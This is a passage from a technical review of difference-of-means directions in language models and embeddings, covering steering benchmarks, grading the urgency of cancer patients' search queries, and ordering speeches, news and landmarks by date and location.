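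With more data, the two methods often agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

### Truth in Llama 2

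Marks and Tegmark tested their probe on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They built directions from true and false statements about cities, then tried to change how Llama 2 judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They added the direction to the model's vectors for a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured how far the model's answer moved between TRUE and FALSE. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong label as it normally is when that label is correct.

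| Model and change | Average difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, false to true | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 13B, true to false | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 70B, false to true | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 70B, true to false | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so the large gap between them in the 13B model comes from how their directions affect the model, not from how accurately they classify. The 70B model doesn't show the same gap. Across four sets of true and false training statements, averaging did better than logistic regression in all eight comparisons in the 13B model and in six of eight in the 70B model, where its lead was mostly much smaller.

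Adding negated statements ("The city of Denver is not in Vietnam") to the training set raised the average's two scores in the 13B model to 0.85 and 0.97. A city is closely associated with its own country, and statements that pair the two are true when plain and false when negated. Training on both kinds lets this association cancel out, as *flabby* and *firm* might cancel the goodness in a softness direction.

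These directions may not represent truth alone. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It classified truth poorly on many datasets, yet in the 13B model it scored 0.70 and 0.54 at changing the answers about Spanish. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so some of the truth directions' effect may come from probability.

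### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many more methods on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from automatically written labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, such as "references to JSON objects and their properties". Language models generated texts with and without each concept. Subtracting one group's average from the other's is the same arithmetic as averaging the differences between seed pairs, though these texts aren't seed pairs.

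The detection score is the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

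| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The average and the trained probe detect concepts equally well, but the average steers more than twice as well. Marks and Tegmark's finding therefore also holds, on average, for hundreds of other concepts. Neither direction steers well, though, whereas asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

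The detection scores are less impressive when compared with a classifier that only counted words, which reached 0.914 without using Gemma. That classifier put 8.6% of the comparisons in the wrong order, compared with 5.8% for the average, so using Gemma's vectors removed about a third of the errors. Texts about JSON contain the word *JSON*, and a concept that changes the vocabulary this much is easy to spot, while formality in paraphrases is harder to detect.

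Principal components did worst of the methods mentioned here, with a detection score of 0.652. But Wu and colleagues computed them only from texts that had the concept. The first component of such texts shows how they differ from each other, which may have nothing to do with the concept they share. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the principal component of difference vectors would work.

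Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object to the result for sparse autoencoders, arguing in *Steering LLMs?* that the automatic labels often described the features poorly. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags, such as "baseball", that users put on Stack Exchange posts. With the new labels, features steered the 9B model about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

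This shows that a well-chosen feature can steer a model, but not that autoencoders beat averaging. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags on each forum and tuned the strength separately for every feature, whereas AxBench required a direction for each concept on a fixed list and used one strength for all the features. The new tags were probably also easier targets, since prompting scored higher with them too. A researcher who starts from a property may find that the autoencoder's dictionary has no feature for it.

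### Sentences written by an agent

AxBench supplied labelled examples for every concept. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, had a language-model agent write them instead. The agent takes a concept's name and writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, which closely resemble each other except that only some contain the concept. It then finds the concept's direction by subtracting one group's average vector from the other's. A text's score is the highest dot product between this direction and any of the text's token vectors.

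They tested this on ten AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the texts without the concept were "hard" ones on a closely related topic, such as code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON. The comparison included an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's vectors.

| Method | AUC, all texts | AUC, hard texts only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's sentences, averaged | 0.892 | 0.856 |
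| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The agent's directions lost little accuracy on the hard texts, which suggests that they measure more than topic. But there were only 48 hard texts across the ten concepts, so the second column is imprecise. In steering, the agent's directions scored 0.20 and the autoencoder's features scored 0.02. Autoencoder features scored 0.165 in AxBench, which used a different judge and different concepts, so steering scores from separate studies aren't comparable.

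GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, wrote good enough seed pairs from a short description, so nobody had to collect the examples. This is useful for anyone applying the method, and the model could presumably write pairs for formality or urgency as well.

### Principal components and faulty programs

Ribeiro and colleagues directly compared averages with the principal component of the differences. They built directions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. They then used the directions to pick the correct program out of four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

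Across the many prompts and ways of reading the vectors they tried, with training and test tasks from the same benchmark, averages picked the correct program 56.7% of the time on BigCodeBench and 52.8% on HumanEval. Principal components did so about 48% of the time on both. Averaging was the only choice that was better on both benchmarks. Reading the last token, for example, worked better than averaging over all the program's tokens on HumanEval but worse on BigCodeBench. But the advantage of averaging is modest, and on HumanEval the choice of model mattered far more.

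Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues bears on how to choose seeds. A correct program and a failed attempt usually differ in style and structure as well as correctness, so they made cleaner pairs by introducing a single bug into a correct program, such as changing a plus to a minus. On BigCodeBench, directions from these pairs reached 83.3% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind. When used to choose among four independently written programs, the directions were right only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The best possible choice of layer raised this only to 36.8%. The loss was much smaller on HumanEval, where the cleaner pairs gave 47.6%.

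Using every available bug instead of one per task didn't help, so noise isn't the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. Closely matched pairs therefore aren't always the best seeds, because the pairs also have to differ in the same way as the texts to be scored. Lyu and colleagues' formality seeds meet this condition, since the test texts are paraphrases too.

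### Several directions for one style

Some styles may be too varied for a single direction to capture. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, tried to make the Chinese model Qwen 1.5 14B answer questions in the style of Shakespeare or of the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Each of their pairs has two answers with the same content, one in the target style and one in ordinary modern language.

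The DRESS method works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between words. It selects the heads in which a classifier best separates the two styles. In each one, it finds the K strongest components of the difference vectors, v₁ to v_K, and adds a mixture of them while the model generates text. The table gives an overall score in percent, which is the product of measures of style, preserved meaning and fluency.

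| Method | *Dream of the Red Chamber* | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| First principal component | 16.7 | 21.1 |
| Prompt with examples | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| DRESS, fixed mixture | 23.8 | 26.9 |
| DRESS, adaptive mixture | 29.1 | 28.9 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a single direction is insufficient for a style. The fixed version of DRESS is weak evidence for this, because it also adds a single direction in each head. It sets the strength of each component to the average difference's projection onto it, so apart from an overall scale, the vector it adds is

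Σᵢ (d · vᵢ) vᵢ

which is the average difference d without the parts that lie outside the subspace. Its lead over the plain average comes from choosing the heads and discarding those parts.

The adaptive version does use several directions. At each token, it compares the current vector with the average for the target style and gives more weight to the components that are still lacking. This adds 5.3 points for the Chinese novel and 2.0 for Shakespeare. Some of the gain may come from varying the overall strength rather than the mix of directions, but the larger gain for the Chinese novel fits Ma and colleagues' explanation that its style is a complex mix of classical Chinese and deep cultural references. A sentence can have one without the other, and in a single score, more of one could make up for a lack of the other.

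### Detection without control

In all these comparisons, the average steered at least somewhat, but it can also fail completely. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports directions, including a difference between averages, that detect a condition perfectly (AUC 1.000) but don't produce the intended behaviour when added to the model's vectors. The paper also reports that two very different directions, with a cosine of only 0.11 between them, both detected the same condition almost perfectly.

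This is possible because a property can usually be detected along many directions. Suppose formal texts have higher values than casual ones on two perpendicular axes, and later layers of the model use only the first. Either axis is enough to detect formality, but changing a text's value on the second does not affect the model's output. Detection scores would not show which axis the model uses.

If a direction ranks texts correctly, the property can be read linearly from the embeddings. That is enough for scoring text, and the choice between averaging and a trained probe depends on how many labelled examples are available. To show that the model itself uses the direction, researchers need to change the model's activations along it, compare the effect with that of random directions, and check whether other properties change too. Users who only have output embeddings can't run this test because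 they can't access the model's layers.

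## Grading the urgency of cancer patients' queries

Output embeddings are enough for scoring text, though they don't allow steering. A hospital with a modern search engine may already compute them for every query. Řeháček and colleagues (2026) used them to grade questions typed into the search box of a Czech cancer centre. They wanted a safety check that needs little computation for AI assistants that answer patients, since a question about side effects can describe an emergency.

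The researchers worked with oncologists to define three scales, each graded from 0 to 2. Medical urgency measures how soon someone needs medical care, and psychological urgency measures acute distress. Topic sensitivity measures how emotionally loaded the subject is, with administrative questions graded 0.

### From query pairs to grades

Řeháček and colleagues first grouped 79,658 search queries into topics with the clustering program BERTopic. A typical seed pair for the urgency scales consists of a real query and a more urgent rewrite on the same topic, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. An invented example is "nausea after chemotherapy" and "vomiting for two days after chemotherapy, can't keep water down". The two queries differ in degree on the same side of a scale, like *good* and *awesome*, so they are neither paraphrases nor antonyms.

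Řeháček and colleagues computed the feature direction separately for each of four embedding models and each scale. They used different topics in the training pairs and the test queries, so a direction couldn't do well just because the topics overlapped.

A query's score is its projection onto the direction, and two thresholds turn the score into a grade. For medical urgency, scores below −0.043 get grade 0, scores above 0.082 get grade 2, and those in between get grade 1.

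Zero has no special meaning on this scale. The seed pairs determine only the order of the queries, so setting the thresholds between grades requires graded examples. The thresholds are also valid only for the embedding method used to set them. If a new model version shifted every embedding by the same vector, the ranking would stay the same but the old thresholds would be wrong.

### Quadratic-weighted kappa

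With three ordered grades, confusing 0 with 2 is worse than confusing 0 with 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa takes this into account by squaring the distance between two grades:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² pᵢqⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater graded i and the second graded j. pᵢ is the share of all items that the first rater graded i, and qⱼ is the share that the second graded j, so the denominator is the disagreement we would expect if the raters' grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the agreement expected by chance gives 0.

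In *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, Li, Gao and Yu (2023) recalculated kappa for a radiologist who had graded liver tumours' response to treatment on a three-grade scale. Of 31 judgements, 24 matched the reference standard, six were one grade off and one was two grades off. The average squared distance from the reference is therefore (6 × 1 + 1 × 4)/31, or 0.32. If the two sets of grades were unrelated but had the same frequencies, it would be 1.27, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.32/1.27, or 0.75. Unweighted kappa, which counts all errors equally, is only 0.57.

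Kappa also depends on how common each grade is (*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, 2026). For example, a grader might be right 80% of the time and one grade off otherwise, with errors on the middle grade split evenly between too high and too low. If the three grades are equally common, this grader's kappa is 0.84. If 90% of the items are grade 0 and the other two grades make up 5% each, it is 0.65. Adding many urgent queries to a test set can therefore give a higher kappa than the hospital's ordinary queries would.

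### Agreement with oncologists and language models

The test set had 200 queries, each graded by two oncologists. Only 90 were real. GPT-5.4, a leading OpenAI model from March 2026, wrote the other 110 because high-risk queries are rare in search logs.

| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and oncologists' grades | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
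| The two oncologists | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The directions for the two kinds of urgency come within about 0.15 of the oncologists' agreement with each other, while the direction for sensitivity falls short by 0.33. Řeháček and colleagues don't rank systems on sensitivity, partly because the oncologists' final grades follow one of several possible conventions.

The directions were compared with GPT-5.4 and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (a version made for safety classification). The directions did not differ significantly from the open-weight models in grading urgency. Řeháček and colleagues don't claim the same for GPT-5.4.

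Finding no significant difference between the methods is a weak result with so few queries. Řeháček and colleagues calculate that the sample can only establish that the methods are within 0.18 of each other, which is larger than the gap between the medical-urgency direction and the oncologists. They also chose settings on the test set, so the directions would probably do somewhat worse on new queries.

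The directions have a much clearer advantage in speed. The safeguard model took 2.9 seconds per query because it wrote about 360 tokens before answering. An embedding model reads the query once, and scoring then takes one dot product per scale. In end-to-end measurements, the directions handled about 30 times as many queries in the same time.

### Emergencies and false alarms

Missing an emergency is the most serious safety failure. Řeháček and colleagues counted an emergency as missed only if it received grade 0, since either higher grade should lead to some clinical action. On 28 real queries that described clear physical emergencies, the direction missed none, though it gave four of them grade 1. The safeguard model missed eight. With longer reasoning, it missed 12 and took 7.0 seconds per query.

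The oncologists did not label these 28 queries. Among nine emergencies that clinicians had labelled, the direction missed none and the safeguard model missed one. The true miss rate could also be fairly high despite zero misses in 28, since a system that missed one emergency in ten would still catch all 28 about 5% of the time.

The direction's caution led to false alarms. It gave grade 1 or 2 to 26 of 133 harmless real queries (19.5%), whereas the safeguard model escalated none. The two systems therefore make opposite trade-offs between missed emergencies and false alarms. These counts don't show which one separates emergencies from harmless queries better, because a system that escalated every query would also miss no emergencies.

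False alarms can outnumber emergencies. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 queries are emergencies and the rest are harmless. The direction would flag the 10 emergencies along with about 193 harmless queries, so only about one flagged query in twenty would be an emergency. That may be fine if a flag only adds a line with the hospital's phone number, but not if a nurse has to read every flagged query.

A hospital can move the thresholds to suit its staff, which it can't do with a language model that only returns a grade. Řeháček and colleagues set theirs to maximize macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three grades and so has no special penalty for missed emergencies. If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless check, a hospital should escalate whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/101, or about 1%. To do this, it would need enough graded real queries to estimate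 that probability at each score.

Moving the thresholds doesn't change how well the direction ranks queries. The AUC, which measures ranking alone, was 0.89 for medical urgency and 0.93 for psychological urgency.

### Matched topics and the failure on sensitivity

The three directions differ in how well the seed pairs were matched. Řeháček and colleagues had pairs on the same topic for most of the medical-urgency items and about half of the psychological ones, but for none of the sensitivity items. They then measured how much of the variance in the test scores came from differences between topics:

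topic share = variance of the topic averages / total variance

We weight each topic's average by its number of queries. Topic then accounts for 81% of the variation in sensitivity scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the two kinds of urgency. We can therefore predict most of a query's sensitivity score from its topic, without reading how it is worded.

Unmatched pairs can have this effect because a direction points partly towards topic when the two groups of seeds cover different topics, as in the earlier example with *respiratory*. This seems to have happened with sensitivity, where Řeháček and colleagues found that the direction mostly separated clinical queries from administrative ones. That distinguishes grade 0 from grade 1, but does little to distinguish an ordinary clinical question from a distressing one. Keeping training and test topics apart doesn't prevent this problem, because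 the broad difference between clinical and administrative text carries over to new topics.

The comparison supports matching, but it is confounded because sensitivity itself depends on the topic. A question about dying is sensitive however someone words it, so even a perfect sensitivity direction would have a high topic share. The 81% would be suspicious only if topic explained much less of the oncologists' own grades. On the other two scales, psychological urgency had fewer matched pairs than medical urgency but a higher kappa, so the amount of matching doesn't predict kappa there either.

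A cleaner test would change only the matching and keep the property the same. Xenos and colleagues came close to this with ten concepts from AxBench, using either a natural mix of topics or the skewed one described earlier. With the skewed mix, the steering score of a direction built from averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the direction's topic component raised the score to 0.583, so that component had caused the drop. This experiment measured steering, though, whereas Řeháček and colleagues only score text.

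The same subtraction would work poorly for the sensitivity direction because it would also remove much of what the scale is meant to measure. It might be better to use only clinical queries as seeds, pairing ordinary topics with distressing ones. The difference between clinical and administrative text would then cancel out, leaving the difference in emotional weight.

How closely the topics match can matter too. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) trains models of writing style to decide whether two texts have the same author. Authors often return to the same topics, so a model can succeed by learning topics instead of style. Controlling for the conversation the texts came from separated style from content better than controlling only for their broader domain. By analogy, paired medical queries probably need to share more than a broad topic such as chemotherapy.

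### Shuffled labels, paraphrases and synthetic text

Řeháček and colleagues ran a control task in which they shuffled the grades among the queries before computing each direction. Macro-F1 fell to chance, by 0.32 for medical urgency, 0.49 for psychological urgency and 0.37 for sensitivity, so the original results depended on the real grades. The sensitivity direction also passed this check, but shuffling breaks the link between grade and topic as well, so the check can't be used to distinguish a direction for the property from a direction for topics that go with it.

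A second, better check compared the effect of changing a query's grade, but not its topic, with the effect of only paraphrasing it. Changing the grade moved the medical-urgency score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did, and the psychological-urgency score 6.2 times as far. These scores moved the right way in 94 to 99% of cases. For sensitivity, the ratio was only 1.9, and the score moved the right way in 78% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours the urgency directions, because many of their seed pairs were made by the same kind of grade change.

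The paraphrase check also addresses the risk of confusing urgency with machine-written text. If the milder query in a pair is real and the more urgent one is a language model's rewrite, the average difference can include a change from human to machine writing, such as fuller sentences. The test set has the same imbalance. In the pool from which it came, about 65% of the queries with the highest medical urgency and about 97% of those with the highest psychological urgency were synthetic. A direction could therefore score well on the test set partly by detecting machine-written text.

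A language model's paraphrase is also machine-written, so a direction that mainly detected machine-written text should have reacted to paraphrasing about as strongly as to a change of grade. Řeháček and colleagues also used models from different companies to write the training and test queries, which guards against the direction picking up one model's style, but not a style that all the models share. The 28 real emergencies give some further reassurance about medical urgency. Psychological urgency had the highest kappa of the three, 0.81, but this result is less secure than it looks because there were hardly any real high-grade queries to test.

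The two urgency directions also overlap, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.60 depending on the embedding model. Some overlap is reasonable because medical emergencies are frightening. The seed pairs could also contribute to it if the rewrites that describe worse symptoms also sound more upset. Averaging would keep that difference in tone, much as it kept the good/bad component in the directions for kindness and beauty.

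### Instructions to the embedding model

Many embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, such as a request to represent a query for classification, so the same text can have a different embedding for each task. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) introduced an early model of this kind, INSTRUCTOR, trained on 330 datasets with written instructions.

Adding an instruction about the scale raised kappa for medical urgency from 0.21 to 0.65. Instructions also improved the results for psychological urgency but worsened those for sensitivity. A low score for a direction is therefore not good evidence that a model fails to encode the property, since the same model might give a much better direction with a different input.

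Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, help to explain how this can happen. They made embedding models that normally ignore instructions respond to them, by giving more weight to the words that a separate language model attended to when asked a question about the text. On news articles, a trained classifier could already identify the country from the original embeddings with 94 to 96% accuracy. The reweighting barely changed this accuracy, but a score for how well the articles clustered by country rose by 15 to 27 points. The original embeddings already contained the information about country, and the reweighting gave it more influence on the similarity between articles.

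A direction made by averaging should benefit from such a change because, unlike a trained classifier, it doesn't compensate for irrelevant variation among the texts, and the instruction reduces that variation. But instructions may also add information. On single sentences, where the other words had diluted the relevant ones, the reweighting also raised the classifier's accuracy by 3 to 11 points. Search queries are short too, so either effect could have helped grade urgency.

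It is less certain that the embedding models responded to the instruction's meaning. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 instructions with eight embedding models in *Your Prompt Should Do More*. On a task of matching science questions to answers, relevant instructions mostly did better on average, but they made up only 14 to 57% of the top scorers, depending on the model. With one of the strongest models, a string of random keystrokes was among the best instructions. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025) found no consistent advantage for relevant prompts in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, though these older models were never trained to follow instructions.

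Řeháček and colleagues suspect that the instructions suppress information about topic, which sensitivity depends on. If so, that alone could explain the whole pattern, because weakening this information would help a direction for urgency and harm one for sensitivity, even if the word "urgent" had no effect on the model. Repeating the test with an unrelated instruction of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

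The choice of instruction wording can also inflate a result. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models on 11 tasks, with around 40 reasonable instructions per task. For most combinations of model and task, scores varied by only a few percent, but for some the standard deviation was 30 to 45% of the average. Choosing the best wording could raise a score by up to ten percentage points. An increase in kappa from 0.21 to 0.65 is probably too large to come from lucky wording alone, but anyone who tries several instructions should use some of the queries to choose among them and report the score on the rest.

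With some services, the user is responsible for giving the seed pairs and the scored queries the same instruction. Google's *Embeddings* documentation tells developers using its gemini-embedding-2 model to write the task as a prefix in the text itself and to keep it consistent. If a prefix were missing, the scores would no longer fit the thresholds, and no error message would appear.

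## Ordering speeches by date and places by location

Řeháček and colleagues could pair a query with a more urgent version on the same topic. Speeches can't be paired this way by date, because nobody can turn a speech from 1988 into one from 2019 without changing what it is about. Feuerstein and colleagues therefore took their seeds from the two ends of a timeline or a map. They used only output embeddings from commercial models.

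### Thirty-two years of speeches

Their first dataset contains the State of the Union addresses that US presidents gave from 1988 to 2019. They paired the speeches furthest apart in time, built a date direction from the pairs and compared the order of the scores with the true order by Kendall's τ. For n texts, C is the number of pairs that the scores put in the right order and D the number they put in the wrong order:

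τ = 2(C − D) / (n(n − 1))

Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. If there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

With one seed pair, the scores from Voyage AI's model voyage-lite-01 fluctuated from year to year. They were steadier with more pairs, and Feuerstein and colleagues recommend at least three. The table gives τ with three pairs. For comparison, the last column gives the average τ calculated for a ranking that puts the presidents in the right order but shuffles each president's speeches, assuming one speech a year.

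| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 | ada-002 | Order of presidents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Republican | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Democratic | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Neither model orders the full set of speeches better than sorting them by president would. A τ of 0.79 is good evidence that the direction separates early presidents from late ones, but not that it can order two speeches by the same president. The results within each party look better, particularly the 0.87, but they come from only 16 speeches, or 120 pairs, per party. The gap between 0.71 and 0.80 on the Democratic speeches amounts to five or six pairs.

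The seeds may also inflate these figures. Feuerstein and colleagues mention leaving the seeds out of the ranking for a later dataset of news, but not for the speeches. Seeds tend to land at the expected ends of a direction they helped define. If they stayed in, a ranking of the Democratic speeches that put three early seeds first and three late seeds last, and otherwise only put Clinton's speeches before Obama's, would average 0.78. Keeping the seeds in could also help explain why τ rose with more pairs, since each new pair would add two easy items to the ranking.

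With three seed pairs, splitting the speeches by party hardly changes how well they are matched, because the three earliest and three latest speeches in the full set are all by Republicans.

### Five years of daily news

The second dataset covers the World section of a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025. Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each day's headlines and subheadings into one vector per day, then chose the seed days in three ways:

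- **Extremes:** the first K days of the period against the last K.
- **Random:** 2K days drawn at random and split into "early" and "late" without regard to date.
- **Random but ordered:** 2K days drawn at random and sorted by date, with the first half as the early seeds.

Extremes gave high correlations in every model tested. Random days placed in order did even better when K was large. Random days with arbitrary labels did much worse, so both the days and their order mattered.

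Ordered random days can beat the ends of the timeline, even though their early and late seeds are closer together. The average gap is about half the period with ordered random days and nearly the whole period with extremes. Overlapping news coverage may explain this. The first 20 days of a newspaper series report many of the same stories, so their leftovers, in the sense used earlier for noisy pairs, are not independent, and averaging more of them removes less. Days scattered over five years share fewer stories. Feuerstein and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for the advantage appearing only at larger K.

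The random control shows that not just any direction in a thousand-dimensional space would sort the days. But it can't distinguish time from news topics, just as shuffling the grades of patient queries couldn't distinguish sensitivity from topic. Feuerstein and colleagues call the arrow of time "an intrinsic property distributed across the dataset", which is fair if it means that the newspaper's content kept drifting throughout the period.

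### Between the seeds and beyond them

The direction ordered days that lay between its seeds but failed on days before or after them. Seeds closer to the days being ordered worked better, but longer periods were easier to order than short ones, probably because the news differs from one week to the next mostly by chance.

One possible reason is that the topics in the news change. A direction from 2020 to 2021 may largely measure the course of the pandemic, which is little help in ordering events in 2024. Another possible reason is that time follows a curve in the embedding space. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, examined GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a τ of 0.97 when measured along the curve. A straight direction can follow a short stretch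 of such a curve, but not the whole curve.

Extending a direction beyond the dates used to fit it may be easier within one narrow subject. In *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026) sorted about three million research conclusions into 407 topics. Classifiers trained within each topic distinguished the earliest quarter from the latest with an average accuracy of 84.7%. In three topics, the researchers also used linear regression to predict publication years. Papers from after their cutoff date tended to get later predicted years than earlier papers, though the two groups overlapped widely. If the regression was fitted only to the older papers, it extended somewhat beyond their dates.

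### Landmarks on a map

For places, Feuerstein and colleagues embedded only the names of landmarks with Google's text-embedding-004. They used two seed pairs for each coordinate and added some places as extremes, such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault.

| Coordinate | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Longitude | 0.94 | 0.80 |

They then rescaled the scores to the real range of coordinates and drew a map. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu were close to their true positions, but the Statue of Liberty was far off. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that its many replicas around the world caused the error, or that the ordinary words *statue* and *liberty* did. Either would be a problem with the name rather than the direction, much like the problem with *mammoth* in the ranking of animals by size.

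### A circle projected on a line

Longitude wraps around, so travelling east from 179° soon leads to −179°. If a model arranged places in a circle, no single straight direction could put them all in order. Suppose that, in an invented space, a place at longitude θ has the vector (cos θ, sin θ), with longitudes rounded. Subtracting New Orleans from Dhaka then gives the direction (0, 2).

| Place | Longitude | Vector | Score |
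|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | −90° | (0, −1) | −1 |
| London | 0° | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Baghdad | 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Dhaka | 90° | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Osaka | 135° | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Fiji | 180° | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The scores rise correctly from New Orleans to Dhaka and then fall, so Osaka ties with Baghdad and Fiji with London. Choosing other seeds changes where the scores peak but still leaves ties, because the score is always cos(θ − φ), where φ is the angle of the direction, and this rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other. A second direction, *London* minus *Fiji*, gives the other coordinate, and the two scores together determine θ.

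A straight direction can still do well on real landmarks, because many famous ones lie within one half of the world. New York and Bangkok, for example, are about 174° of longitude apart. The r of 0.94 is therefore consistent with either a circle or a flat map.

To look for a circle, Feuerstein and colleagues divided a set of well-known cities into three arcs and built a separate direction for each.

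| Arc | Width | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 93° | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 121° | 0.45 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 146° | 0.85 |

The third arc crosses the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. On a flat map cut at that line, the direction from Tokyo to Manhattan would run west across Asia and Europe. Ordering places along that direction would put Sydney before Tokyo and Los Angeles after Manhattan, reversing the order on each side of the ocean. A τ of 0.85 would be hard to get from such a map, so this result does count against it.

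The city ordering is weaker evidence for a circle. The input for each city included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so a direction could order the cities well by sorting their countries. Each arc could also come out in order if the model merely gave nearby places similar vectors, even without the whole set forming a ring. A stronger test would fit a single plane to some of the cities and check whether the others lie in order around it. Feuerstein and colleagues say they are working on a circular projection.

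### Circles that models use

Researchers have already found circles for calendar words. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, trained a circular probe, which looks for two directions whose scores for day number a (0 to 6) match

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved the model's vector to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a question about that other day, so the circle contains most of what the model uses to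 answer.

They also found that "very early on Monday" shifted the vector towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hour moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. The weekdays seem to be seven separate states arranged in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them.

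These experiments needed access to the models' layers, but circles also appear in output embeddings. Modell and colleagues found that an OpenAI embedding model arranges the dates of the year in one loop and names of colours in another.

The closest case to longitude is position in the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked seven large open models what lies near a given star or constellation. In six of them, a linear fit to the internal vectors recovered positions on a sphere, with a median error of 12° to 21° in the best cases. They ruled out a flat star chart because the coordinate that would jump at the chart's edge did not appear on its own. The spherical structure was much weaker when the prompts weren't about nearness in the sky. So models can represent positions that wrap around, but this doesn't establish that commercial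 embeddings do so for cities.

### Trained probes for space and time

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict locations and dates from Llama 2's internal vectors for tens of thousands of names. For the largest model, R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

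Two seed pairs provide far less information than this. Squaring Feuerstein and colleagues' correlations gives 0.89 for longitude and 0.63 for latitude. These figures assume the best possible rescaling of the scores and come from famous landmarks, so they don't show that two pairs can match a trained probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had a similar difficulty outside their training range. When they left out a whole country, the probe usually put its places in the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong distance. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. In the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

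They also tested whether the model uses information about dates, which Feuerstein and colleagues could not do. They found a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 whose value followed the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work, so the model uses at least some of this information.

### Time or changing vocabulary

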